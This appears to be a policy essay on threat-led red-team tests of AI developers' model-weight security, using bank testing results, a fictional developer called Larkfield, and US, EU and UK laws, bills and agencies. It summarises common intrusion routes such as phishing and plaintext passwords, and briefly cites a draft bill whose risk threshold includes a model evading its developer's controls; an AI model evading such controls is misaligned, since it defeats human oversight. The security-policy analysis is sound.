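| The red team removed the file without help | Larkfield takes real weights off every system on the route and trains no stronger model there |
| The red team removed the file after a leg-up | Larkfield puts no new copies of the weights on the affected systems |
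| The red team read the file but couldn't remove it | No limit, but Larkfield must meet the dates in its plan |

A limit on training makes sense in the first case because Larkfield would otherwise build a more valuable target on a network that testers had just stolen from. At about $960,000 per idle day, a two-week pause would cost around $13.4 million. That is expensive but bearable, whereas an open-ended pause could let less careful rivals overtake the company that agreed to a test.

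Withdrawing the released model from customers would achieve little if a thief could reach the weights through the research cluster, since they would still be stored there. It would make more sense if the route ran through the machines that serve the model to customers.

Developers' own safety frameworks could set the trigger for such limits, because a test would show whether a developer has kept its promises about protecting weights, which METR compared. Suppose Larkfield has promised security against crime syndicates, but three hired testers remove the dummy file in 12 weeks without help. That is about a quarter of a syndicate's effort, so Larkfield has broken its promise. Its framework should say beforehand which test results count as a shortfall and what the company will stop doing until it has fixed the problem. Otherwise, people with a launch date to meet will make those decisions after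 the results arrive.

The test authority would learn the result at once through its test manager. Larkfield should also tell a national security agency if the log search finds anything suspicious. GFMA expects financial firms to share a significant finding with others that may have the same vulnerability, and AI developers could do this through the authority without naming the tested company. After the retest, Larkfield could publish a short statement saying that the testers had reached the weights, whether they had needed help, and when the repair was confirmed. Announcing the result earlier would encourage attackers to look for the vulnerability before it was fixed.

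### Penalties and concealment

The usual argument against punishing a bad result is that firms would hide their weaknesses. A bank that expected a fine for every flag the testers captured could leave fragile systems out of scope, choose undemanding testers or provide leg-ups too late to be useful. Its results would improve, but the authority would learn less about its weaknesses.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose someone at Larkfield finds a forgotten copy of the weights before the test. Reporting it would cost the company an amount *F*. If the company hides it, there is a chance *q* that the authority finds out and imposes a cost *C*. Looking only at the money, hiding the copy is cheaper whenever

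*q* × *C* < *F*

If the authority discovers one hidden copy in ten and reporting the copy brings a $20 million fine, being caught must cost more than $200 million for reporting to be cheaper than hiding it. If reporting leads only to a $1 million repair, being caught needs to cost only more than $10 million.

The authority can waive fines for weaknesses that a developer reports or a red team finds, and penalize only concealment and repairs that are late without good reason. With no penalties at all, a developer could leave the weaknesses unrepaired and train its next model on the same cluster.

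A limit on training can discourage developers from reporting weaknesses because it costs them money, even if the authority doesn't intend it as a punishment. If reporting a weakness leads to the $13.4 million pause and the authority catches only a tenth of all concealment, being caught must cost the developer more than $134 million to deter it from hiding the weakness. The authority could do more by improving its chances of detecting concealment, for example by interviewing the testers without the developer present, comparing drafts of their report and searching for unlisted copies of the weights. If it caught half of all concealment, a penalty of about $27 million would be enough.

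## What the tests have found in banks and whether they have made banks safer

Each year the UK regulators publish an anonymised summary of CBEST findings. Authorities elsewhere in Europe publish less, mostly the number of tests. These sources provide fairly good evidence of how testers get into banks, but much less evidence of whether banks are harder to break into afterwards.

### The 2025 CBEST findings

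The Bank of England's 2025 report covers 13 assessments and groups the weaknesses that red teams exploited into five areas:

- **Infrastructure and data.** Firms had configured their machines inconsistently or left known flaws unpatched. Some had not encrypted stored data strongly enough.
- **Identity and access.** Passwords were weak or sat in plain text. Administrators' accounts, and the accounts that programs use, often had more access than they needed.
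- **Detection and response.** Badly tuned alarms missed the early stages of attacks and failed to pick up data leaving the firm.
- **Networks.** Firms had not walled off their critical systems, or had not separated the systems where programmers write software from the live ones.
- **Staff.** Employees fell for phishing and kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was contacting them.

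The most common techniques fit together into one attack, very little of which requires a secret software flaw. The testers collect employees' names and job titles from public pages and use them to write a convincing email, or they come in through a supplier. They make a trusted program on the machine load their malicious code, so that the code still runs after a restart. Then they find a password on a shared drive and log in to other machines with the same remote access tools that administrators use.

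The simulated attackers were most often highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, who wanted to cause disruption or make money. The scenarios most often involved a compromised supplier, the manipulation of staff, or an insider.

Firms also rated their own threat intelligence work, and on average they beat their own targets in all four categories. They rated themselves highest on day-to-day intelligence operations, which had been among the weakest categories in the two previous reports. This self-reported gain is one of the few clear improvements in the series.

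### What "469 successful tactics" counts

The Bank of England says it identified 469 successful tactics across the 2025 tests, an average of 36 per assessment. In MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue that the Bank uses, a tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. The catalogue contains fewer than 20 tactics, so the total must count the same ones many times. The Bank presumably adds one to the total each time a red team achieves one of these aims.

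The banks' failure rate can't be calculated from the number of successful attempts, because the Bank doesn't publish how many attempts failed. If the testers made 500 attempts, the banks stopped almost none of them, but if the testers made 5,000, the banks stopped more than 90%.

Even as a count of successful tactics, the figure doesn't measure how insecure the banks were. Suppose one bank has an undivided network, and the testers get from a receptionist's laptop to the payment system in five steps. Another bank has divided its network well, and the testers take 20 steps, need help from the bank, and still don't reach their target. The second bank adds more successful tactics to the total, even though it is harder to break into. Longer tests with more scenarios would also raise the figure.

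The only comparable total is in the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023), a letter to firms that cites over 350 findings at 14 firms, or about 25 each. But a finding is a weakness that the testers wrote up, and one finding can make several tactics possible. For example, a single spreadsheet of passwords might let the testers into four systems. The higher figure in 2025 is therefore not evidence that banks became less secure.

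### The same weaknesses in three reports

The 2022 letter doesn't break down its findings. The regulators first published a full report in 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA, BoE and PRA publish annual CBEST thematic report* (2023). The table compares the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) with its 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with too much access | Yes, for people and programs | Yes, especially administrators | Yes, for administrators and programs |
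| Passwords left where an intruder can find them | In internal repositories | In plain text and shared folders | In plain text, spreadsheets and shared folders |
| No second login check | On critical assets such as servers | On administrators' logins and critical systems | Recommended as a remedy, but not listed as a weakness |
| Insecure settings or missing patches | Insecure templates and certificates | Inconsistent settings, missing patches | Inconsistent settings, missing patches |
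| Poorly divided networks | Yes | Yes, including development and live systems | Yes, including development and live systems |
| Gaps in monitoring | Missing or short-lived logs | Poorly tuned alarms, missed data theft | Poorly tuned alarms, missed data theft |
| Too much information in public | Job descriptions, websites, social media | Job descriptions on social media | Job descriptions, social media |
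| Weak protection of stored data | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Trouble responding to a detected attack | Too few specialists | Failure to contain the testers | Not listed |

Six of the nine weaknesses appear in all three reports. By 2023, the Bank was calling weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue". American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concluded that such basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions.

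An empty cell is weak evidence that firms have solved a problem, since the reports list only common or significant findings. Poor protection of stored data, for example, dropped off the list in 2024 and returned a year later. The 2023 report also listed what firms did well, such as using strong passwords that resisted cracking and removing intruders before they could affect an important service. The two later reports have no such list, which makes progress harder to see.

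### Results from the TIBER programmes

The Dutch central bank (DNB) has run these tests for longer than any other EU authority. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, its director Steven Maijoor told a conference that DNB had co-ordinated more than 40 TIBER tests since 2018. He said the hackers had mostly got into crucial parts of banks' systems, and that the firms had since taken measures to strengthen their defences.

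This is the nearest thing to a published success rate, but "mostly" could mean 55% or 95%. The rate also depends on whether the testers were given help, known as leg-ups, because a high proportion of teams with help should reach something crucial even at well-defended banks. The share of tests in which the team got there unaided would be more useful.

Authorities across the EU had conducted more than 100 tests by April 2023, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). The number will grow quickly under DORA. Around 80 banking groups had received notice that they must undergo tests, according to an official quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a March 2026 seminar.

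The Netherlands also offers a lighter, modular version called Advanced Red Teaming (ART). The Financial Stability Board's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025) reports ten ART tests in 2025 up to the time of the review, and about 50 firms that could take one. The Board, an international body that co-ordinates financial regulators, describes TIBER as a market-leading practice. It based its review on the Dutch authorities' answers to a questionnaire and on discussions with them and other regulators, so its praise is informed opinion about TIBER's design rather than a measurement of its effect.

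### Why the weaknesses keep coming back

The Bank of England's explanation is that firms make quick repairs without fixing the causes. This is plausible, and the regulators have seen the remediation plans. But readers can't confirm it from the published reports, which don't show whether any firm had the same weakness twice.

The same problems may recur in the reports because each year's report covers different firms. Suppose 39 firms take turns, with 13 tested each year. If every firm kept passwords in spreadsheets until its first test and then stopped, the reports would still list the problem three years in a row. In that case, the tests would be getting firms to fix the problem, but firms still waiting to be tested would not be acting on the reports, which regulators publish partly so that other firms can fix the same problems before their own tests.

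Skilled testers may also always find something. A red team with 14 weeks and a list of targets will keep looking until a control fails, and categories as broad as "identity and access" will cover most of what it finds. If so, the same headings would appear every year however much banks improved. The Bank's 2023 report offers some evidence that defences still make a difference. It states, without giving figures, that firms with more mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated or persistent attackers.

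Banks' systems also change between tests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which comments on the findings in each report, notes that growing organisations acquire more systems and are more likely to be left with outdated ones. A bank could fix everything one test found and then inherit the same problems by buying a competitor.

Repeat tests of the same firms could separate the three main explanations.

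| Explanation | What a second test would find | How hard the testers would have to work |
|---|---|---|
| Firms don't fix the causes | Many findings with the same root causes as before | About as hard as the first time |
| Each year's report covers different firms | Few of the old weaknesses | Harder than at firms on their first test |
| Skilled testers always find something | As many findings as before, with new causes | Harder than the first time |

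Testers' tools also improve, particularly now that testers can use AI agents, so a second team might break in faster even if the bank had become more secure. A regulator could allow for this by comparing firms taking their second test in a given year with firms taking their first that year.

European authorities probably already hold much of the necessary data. The ECB requires red teams to report failed techniques, which would supply the missing denominator for a figure like 469. It also wants the summary for the authority to include the blue team's detections and the root causes of successful attacks.

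DNB may even have two tests of the same institution. In *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019) say that every institution in the core of the Dutch financial system had been tested once by October 2019, and that each was due for a second test by 2021. Both worked at DNB, which itself took part in the pilot round. They describe lessons about running the programme, such as preparing general threat intelligence once for all participants, but publish no test results.

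Firms in the Dutch programme share what they learned in small, strictly confidential meetings, where each expert decides what to tell the others. Hielkema and Kleijmeer credit this confidentiality with making people willing to talk. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the second round of tests went better than the first. DNB could publish one sentence, such as "testers needed more help at seven of the ten firms they tested twice", without exposing any firm.

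### Evidence that testing changes banks

Officials who run the programmes are confident that they work. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, states that what firms learn from its tests makes them stronger. At the Eurofi seminar, an official describing Denmark's experience made a similar claim and added that the findings help senior managers understand what is at stake. Neither gives figures, and both have reason to defend the programmes.

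Neither the CBEST reports from 2022 to 2025 nor the Dutch and EU totals compare tested firms with similar untested ones. Without such a comparison, it would be hard to attribute even a clear improvement to the tests, because banks have other reasons to spend more on security. A fair comparison group is also hard to find, because regulators test the most important firms first, and the rest are smaller and attract different attackers.

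Trends in real attacks don't show whether the tests have made banks safer. The Financial Stability Board reports that Dutch banks' losses from cyber incidents doubled between 2018 and 2020, while DNB was running its tests. Attacks on the sector were also increasing, so the tests may have prevented larger losses or made no difference. An official at the Eurofi seminar said that the financial sector had not yet suffered a major cyber-attack, which could mean that its defences are good or that no capable attacker has made a serious attempt.

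The closest thing to a controlled study is *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which examined a different exercise, the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. The ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that had already succeeded. All of them completed a 395-item questionnaire, and 28 also had to restore systems from backups in a live exercise. The stress test involved no red team, but it resembled a threat-led test in some important ways, because the supervisor examined each bank, kept its results confidential and set no pass mark.

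The researchers first used each bank's characteristics to predict how much it should have been spending on IT security in 2020 and 2021. They called the half that fell furthest below their predictions "laggards". They then compared how the two groups' spending changed after the ECB announced the exercise in March 2023:

effect = (change at laggards) − (change at other banks)

The researchers estimate this difference as 0.596 on a logarithmic scale, which means the laggards' spending rose by about 81% relative to the others' (*e*^0.596 ≈ 1.81). The increase was concentrated among laggards that supervisors questioned closely during the exercise. The researchers found no clear effect among laggards that were questioned less closely.

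All 109 banks took the stress test, so the study compares two groups of tested banks and has no untested group. Some of the catch-up might also have happened anyway, because a bank that spends unusually little for two years will often move back towards normal. Consistent with this, the effect was largest at the most extreme laggards. However, the researchers found no sign that the two groups were already following different trends between 2019 and 2021, although that is a short period. DORA had become law three months before the announcement and may also have pushed the laggards to catch up. Three of the six authors work for the ECB, which ran the stress test.

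Spending more also doesn't necessarily make a bank safer. In the model, significant attacks reported by laggards fell by about half relative to other banks, but the researchers can't rule out that banks changed what they reported. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, successful attacks fell by 24% at laggards and 3% elsewhere, while losses fell by 34% at laggards and 67% elsewhere. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant.

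The study is therefore decent evidence that a supervisor's attention makes neglectful banks spend more, but weak evidence that it makes them harder to attack. It doesn't show what effect a simulated attack has beyond that of the supervisor's attention.

The ECB could learn more about whether the tests make banks safer from the roughly 80 banking groups that must now be tested. They can't all go at once, so it could choose the order partly by lottery. A year later, it could run the same small, unannounced check on groups that had been tested and groups still waiting. For example, it could plant a fake password in a shared folder and time how long each bank took to react when someone used it. This is a suggestion and not part of any existing scheme.

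### Criticisms and the regulators' replies

One objection is that a test shows only how secure a bank was at the time. Twelve weeks of attack every three years cover about 8% of the period, and a bank can replace half its systems before the next test. Regulators largely agree. The ECB calls the tests snapshots, and the Bank of England describes basic security as a continuous effort. They expect firms to keep working on security between tests, and supervisors can check progress against remediation plans. This approach keeps attention on the weaknesses in the last report but does little to reveal new ones.

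Critics can also argue that banks prepare for the tests. A bank knows roughly when it will be tested, so it could tidy up its user accounts and hire extra security analysts for the year. Industry and government speakers at the Eurofi seminar warned against treating resilience as a compliance exercise.

Preparing for a test can still make a bank safer, though. In the stress test study, laggards started spending more in 2023, the year before the exercise. A bank that removes its exposed passwords because testers are coming has still fixed that weakness. Preparation is a problem when the improvement is temporary, such as extra night staff who leave when the test ends. A regulator could check for this by repeating one small part of the attack at an unexpected time.

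The most serious complaint is that banks could find most of the weaknesses in the table for less money, because a competent auditor could find them with a checklist and a scanning tool. For example, a bank can learn that its staff keep passwords in spreadsheets without paying people to imitate a foreign intelligence service. Attacks also account for only some of the major incidents that banks report. According to an official at the seminar, 38% relate to changes in the banks' own IT, and a red team does nothing to prevent those incidents.

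The regulators' best reply is that an attack shows how weaknesses combine, while a checklist treats each one separately. An auditor might rate an exposed password, an account with too many privileges and a missing alarm as three moderate problems. A red team that uses all three to reach the payment system shows the board that together they are a severe problem. The Danish official similarly argued that hackers working on live systems provide insights that traditional testing can't.

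This reply works for banks that already have basic security in place, and regulators seem to accept that others should start with something else. DNB checks whether firms are ready before letting them take even the lighter ART test, and has found that some are not yet mature enough. The Financial Stability Board recommends helping smaller firms build their capabilities first. UK regulators introduced STAR-FS in 2024 to bring a form of threat-led testing to more firms.

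It makes sense for firms of any size to run the cheap checks first, so that an expensive red team can spend its time on harder problems than those a scanner would find.

### What to expect at AI developers

No authority has published results from a threat-led test of an AI developer, so these predictions are inferences from the record of the banks.

The first red teams to test AI developers will probably get in through ordinary weaknesses. Banks have had security departments and supervisors for decades, and testers still find passwords in their shared folders. Larkfield, the fictional developer, has grown quickly and lets 300 researchers run jobs that load its model weights. At least one of them has very likely left a working login in a notebook or a chat message. Cathedral's route into Anthropic's business systems, through software bought from other companies, also resembles the bank tests,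 where compromised suppliers are among the most common scenarios.

Two of the recurring weaknesses would matter more at an AI developer than at a bank. The first is poor separation between development and live systems. A bank's live systems are the main target, but Larkfield's research cluster also holds copies of the weights, including the unreleased model's, so its development systems are a target in themselves. The second is the failure to notice data leaving, which appeared in both the 2024 and the 2025 reports. Noticing it may be the last control left against a thief who already has access to the weights.

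Later tests will probably find the same kinds of weakness again. Critics may say that the programme has failed, and developers may say that testers can always find something. Nobody can settle that argument for banks from the published CBEST reports. An authority for AI developers could avoid this problem by recording the same few measurements from the first test onwards, including failed attempts, the weeks needed to reach each flag, and every leg-up. Using the same dummy weight file each time would make the results easier to compare.

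Even so, the numbers would be small. Suppose five developers were each tested twice, and whether testers needed more time on the second test was as random as a coin toss. Testers would then need more time at all five developers one time in 32, and at four or more almost one time in five. The authority would therefore have to rely more on the details of each attack than on totals.

The comparison with banks fails in other ways. A developer may have fewer outdated systems than a bank that has been running computers since the 1960s, so it might do better on patching and worse on controlling access. The simulated attackers in the 2025 CBEST tests mostly wanted disruption or money, so their successes are weak evidence of how easily someone could move two terabytes out of a training cluster.

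Supervisors also have more power over banks. The ECB's stress test carried no direct penalty, but the results fed into its annual review of each bank, which can lead to higher capital requirements. Lagging banks may have spent more partly for that reason, so a test without such power behind it might change less.

A bank's core systems often last many years, while an AI developer may replace its main training cluster between one test and the next. If Larkfield's second test went better than its first, the company might have learned from its mistakes, or it might just have moved to a data centre with better default settings. The authority could tell these explanations apart more easily by repeating one short part of the attack every few months, starting from the same ordinary researcher's account.

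## Which authority could run such tests of AI developers

A willing AI developer could hire a red team on its own, but it takes a public authority to make the developer do what it would rather avoid, such as putting its weakest systems in scope, letting an outsider see the results and finishing the repairs on time. None of the likely candidates is as well equipped to do this as a central bank is in finance.

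### What lets a central bank run the tests

No bank scheme lists what a test authority needs. The five criteria here are an inference from how the schemes work.

Financial regulators have legal power over the firms they supervise. UK regulators can demand information from a bank, order an outside review at the bank's expense and restrict its business, so a CBEST "request" is hard to refuse. In the EU, DORA imposes a legal duty to test.

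Section 348 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars the regulators from disclosing a firm's confidential information without consent, apart from listed exceptions. Breaking the rule is a crime. A bank's lawyers can therefore tell the board when the regulators may disclose a report on the bank's weaknesses.

The authority needs specialist test managers who can tell when a scope document omits a system it should include or when a leg-up comes too late, but it doesn't need to employ hackers.

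**A working link to the national cyber agency.** In CBEST's early years, GCHQ could review the threat intelligence before the red team used it.

A supervisor has a continuing relationship with the bank, so it knows the bank before the test and follows the repairs for months afterwards. A bank that tried to hide a system by leaving it out of the test's scope would also have to hide it through years of ordinary supervision.

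Legislators can create the legal powers and the confidentiality rules with a single law, if they can agree on one. Hiring specialists takes a year or two, and building trust between an authority and a company takes longer. It would therefore make sense to choose a body that already has the staff and relationships, and give it the legal powers it lacks.

### Laws that reach the model and laws that reach the company

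Current US federal policy is mostly about testing models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it doesn't provide for tests of a developer's own defences.

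The assessments may build on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release. These tests also examine the model.

Some US states have begun to regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires anyone to test these defences with simulated attacks.

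Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this through its AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they are expected to state which attackers their security should withstand, and the suggested safeguards include outside security reviews and red teaming.

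But the Act's investigative powers are narrower than the duty. The AI Office can demand documents about a developer's security and evaluate the model, including through access to source code. These powers probably do not allow it to send a red team into the live systems that store model weights. The Act also applies to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model that a developer uses only internally.

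### Bills and proposals in the United States

The leading federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors. It would require large developers to publish a framework that covers the cybersecurity of nonpublic model weights, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The bill therefore covers developers' own security, but through documents and audits, and the summary doesn't mention penetration tests.

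A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on protecting weights. That official could perhaps use this power to require threat-led tests, but the summary calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

The bill sorts developers by size, which is a rough guide to what a thief could steal. Larkfield, the fictional developer, spends about $350 million a year on its 20,000 training chips, or about $1.05 billion over three years. That is just above the $1 billion spending threshold for a "large" developer and far below the $10 billion threshold for a "very large" one. Larkfield would therefore need a yearly audit but no licensed verifier, even if its unreleased model were as valuable as a bigger rival's.

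The bill was still pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Anthropic has made the proposal closest to a threat-led test. Its June framework for regulating advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026) recommends legally requiring developers to run regular penetration tests covering model weights, secret training methods, training infrastructure and insider threats. Developers would tell a government agency which categories of weakness they had found and report their progress in fixing them. "As the field matures", government agencies would pilot their own tests or joint ones.

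This is a useful start, but a list of categories would tell the agency even less than the summaries that banks' supervisors receive.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, praises its provisions on companies' security but considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. Evaluators would need no licence, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), blocking a model would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's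 controls. Poor protection of a model's weights would probably not meet that standard on its own.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft translates the June framework's ideas but leaves out some things the company wants to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft may therefore not include the framework's trials of government testing. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

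| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it reaches | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | The model | Voluntary access for government testing |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company's security | A published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The company's security | A published framework |
| EU AI Act | In force | Both | Adequate cybersecurity; evaluation of the model |
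| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Both | A framework and yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Both | Developers' own penetration tests, then trials of government ones |
| Anthropic's October draft | Under revision | Both | Outside evaluation; provisions on company security |

### The candidates

The table assesses each candidate against the five criteria. The judgements are inferences from each body's present powers and work.

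| Candidate | Legal power over a developer's security | Confidentiality | Specialist staff | Link to cyber agency | Continuing relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None | Voluntary agreements and trade secret law | Good on models, less so on attacking networks | Works with the NSA and CISA | Yes, but about models |
| CISA (US) | None | Strong for information that companies volunteer | Good on networks, but cut in 2025 | It is the civilian cyber agency | Limited |
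| NSA (US) | None | Strong, through classification | Very good on state attackers | It is an intelligence agency | Growing, through the executive order |
| State regulators (US) | Some, through frameworks and fines | Varies by state | Few AI specialists | Weak | Just beginning |
| AI Office (EU) | The strongest of the group | Written into the AI Act | Good on models, less so on attacking networks | Indirect | Began with the AI Act |
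| AI Security Institute with the National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | None | Strong at the Centre, which is part of GCHQ | Good on both models and networks | Built in | Voluntary and uncertain |
| Industry body | Only what members accept | Contracts | Members' own experts | Voluntary | Close |

CAISI seems the natural American choice, but it might have little recourse if a developer refused. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos* that it concentrates the federal government's expertise on frontier AI but lacks the statutory authority and resources for its mission. They want Congress to establish it in law and give it at least $84 million a year. Its testing agreements also appear to cover only models that companies plan to release, so the unreleased models that a foreign state might most want to steal could fall outside them.

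A discussion draft from June, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have established CAISI in law and had it write voluntary security standards. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, along with a federal law that would override the states' rules. Companies have an obvious interest in dealing with one federal body instead of several states, but that doesn't make the idea wrong.

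The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows how to attack a network, and the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives it confidentiality rules that suit the work. The act shields security information that companies volunteer from public records requests and limits its use against them. These protections encourage companies to be open, but they would also make it harder to force a company to fix what a test finds.

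The NSA knows the most about state attackers, but it has a conflict of interest that no bank supervisor has. It also breaks into foreign systems, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own operations. If NSA testers found a new flaw in software that Larkfield uses, Larkfield would want it fixed, while another part of the agency might want it kept secret. The terms of a test would therefore have to require the NSA to disclose any new flaws it finds.

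New York is an unexpected candidate. Its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and insurers it licenses to carry out yearly penetration tests. These tests are ordinary rather than threat-led, but the department knows how to supervise them. However, it has no intelligence service to support it, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit and reporting duties of this kind.

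The UK is better equipped technically than legally to run such tests. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre already comments on the yearly CBEST findings. But neither can compel a developer to take part, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the Institute show that voluntary cooperation can be unreliable.

An industry body would have the developers' trust and technical knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum already handles some of the information-sharing. But Mitch and colleagues found that enforcement in industry-led security regimes for the electricity grid and payment cards still depended on powers authorised by government. A body funded by its members' fees would also find it hard to order the largest of them to stop training a model.

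Dividing the work among agencies would be better than giving it all to one. In the United States, CAISI or its successor in the Commerce Department could order the test, approve its scope and follow up on repairs. The NSA would review the scenarios and lend a few testers, and CISA could supply others. This division follows the original CBEST arrangement, but the Commerce Department would need legislation to do its part. The EU could pair the AI Office with a national cyber agency, but would first have to clarify the office's power to order such a test. The UK would need a new law more than new staff.

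### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues describe three regimes that would hold developers to common security standards and a fourth option that relies on cooperation. They based these options on interviews and seven American compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Option | Who runs it | Who is covered | Place of penetration testing | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
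| Mandatory standards | A new institute within the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Developers of general-purpose models, in tiers | NSA or CISA testers attack developers in the top tier | Fines, suspended operations, publicity |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency | Developers that supply federal agencies | Accredited private assessors, chosen by the developer | Loss of authorisation |
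| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Members | Outside audits and regular vulnerability scans | Loss of the certificate, publicity |
| Voluntary cooperation | Existing agencies | Developers that ask | Government tests on offer | None |

The mandatory regime would sort developers by the number of computing operations used to train their models. Those above 10²⁶ operations would face government penetration tests, regular audits and continuous reporting. Those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have yearly audits, and those below 10²³ could certify themselves. The institute would receive the testers' results and use them to recommend improvements to the developer's security plan.

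A developer that failed would first get a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical problems and 90 for moderate ones. Illustrative fines start at $100,000 for late paperwork. Those for systemic failures start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million a day until the developer fixes the failures. For repeated or severe violations, the institute could also halt training or deployment.

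RAND suggests capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%, which could weaken them. If Larkfield earned $2 billion a year, its fines would stop at $40 million, which it would reach after six days at the daily rate. Further delay would add no fines, so the authority would have to rely on its power to halt training. Mitch and colleagues found that existing regimes use their penalties sparingly and mostly as a deterrent, but fines that stop growing within a week would be a weak deterrent.

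The regime's mandatory standards would generally target levels 3 and 4 of RAND's five security levels, which are numbered to match its five categories of attacker. A developer could meet the standards and still be unable to keep out a top-tier state attacker (category 5). Only the federal authorisation scheme requires level 5, and only where a model handles Secret or Top Secret data. That scheme relies on private assessors, so one of the weaker tests would apply to the strictest requirement in any of the four options.

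RAND rates the mandatory regime best for security and worst for the burden on industry, and the voluntary option the reverse. It doesn't recommend one, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become. The mandatory regime has a clear advantage for running threat-led tests, because only it lets the authority insist on attacking a system the developer would prefer to leave out.

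### Starting with volunteers

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne propose a programme that could begin without a new regulator. The Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies would set up red team exercises, starting with one or two major AI companies that volunteer. Two or three more could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that the government designates as critical infrastructure or that hold federal contracts above a certain value.

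The results would be classified, but participating companies would share anonymised lessons. Although the programme focuses on tampering, its infrastructure exercises would send testers into training data stores, computing clusters and development pipelines, where they could also try to steal a dummy weight file at little extra cost.

The model is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise in which an NSA red team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team got further than officials had thought possible with such simple tools, and the exercise helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. This is good evidence that one alarming test can change a government's priorities, but weaker evidence about private companies, because the Defense Department could order repairs to its own networks and has no such authority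 over Larkfield's.

CBEST also started with volunteers, but the banks that volunteered in 2014 were already under supervision. An AI developer that volunteers can leave if it dislikes the findings, so the first participants should sign an agreement to complete the whole process, including the repairs and a retest.

Because there are so few frontier developers, a programme that includes three to five of them by the second year might already cover much of the American frontier. But the developers most likely to hold out are also those with the most to hide, so the third year matters more than its place at the end of the plan suggests.

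Federal contracts are an awkward basis for requiring developers to take part in tests. They would give the government leverage without waiting for Congress, but a developer could avoid the tests by giving up its contracts, or could lose the contracts for reasons unrelated to security. For example, Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work while the NSA continued to work with it. The company's weights would be just as attractive to a thief after it lost a contract. Designating developers as critical infrastructure would avoid this problem if the designation carried a legal duty to take part.

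### Objections to giving a government this role

The government might leak what it learns from the tests. Classifying the results restricts who may read them but doesn't make the computers that store them more secure. Even if the results are classified, the authority should therefore read the full reports on the developer's premises and keep almost nothing from them.

Tests of models can require companies to hand over more than penetration tests do, since a red team needs only a dummy file as its target. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill that would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. That would create another copy of the weights to protect.

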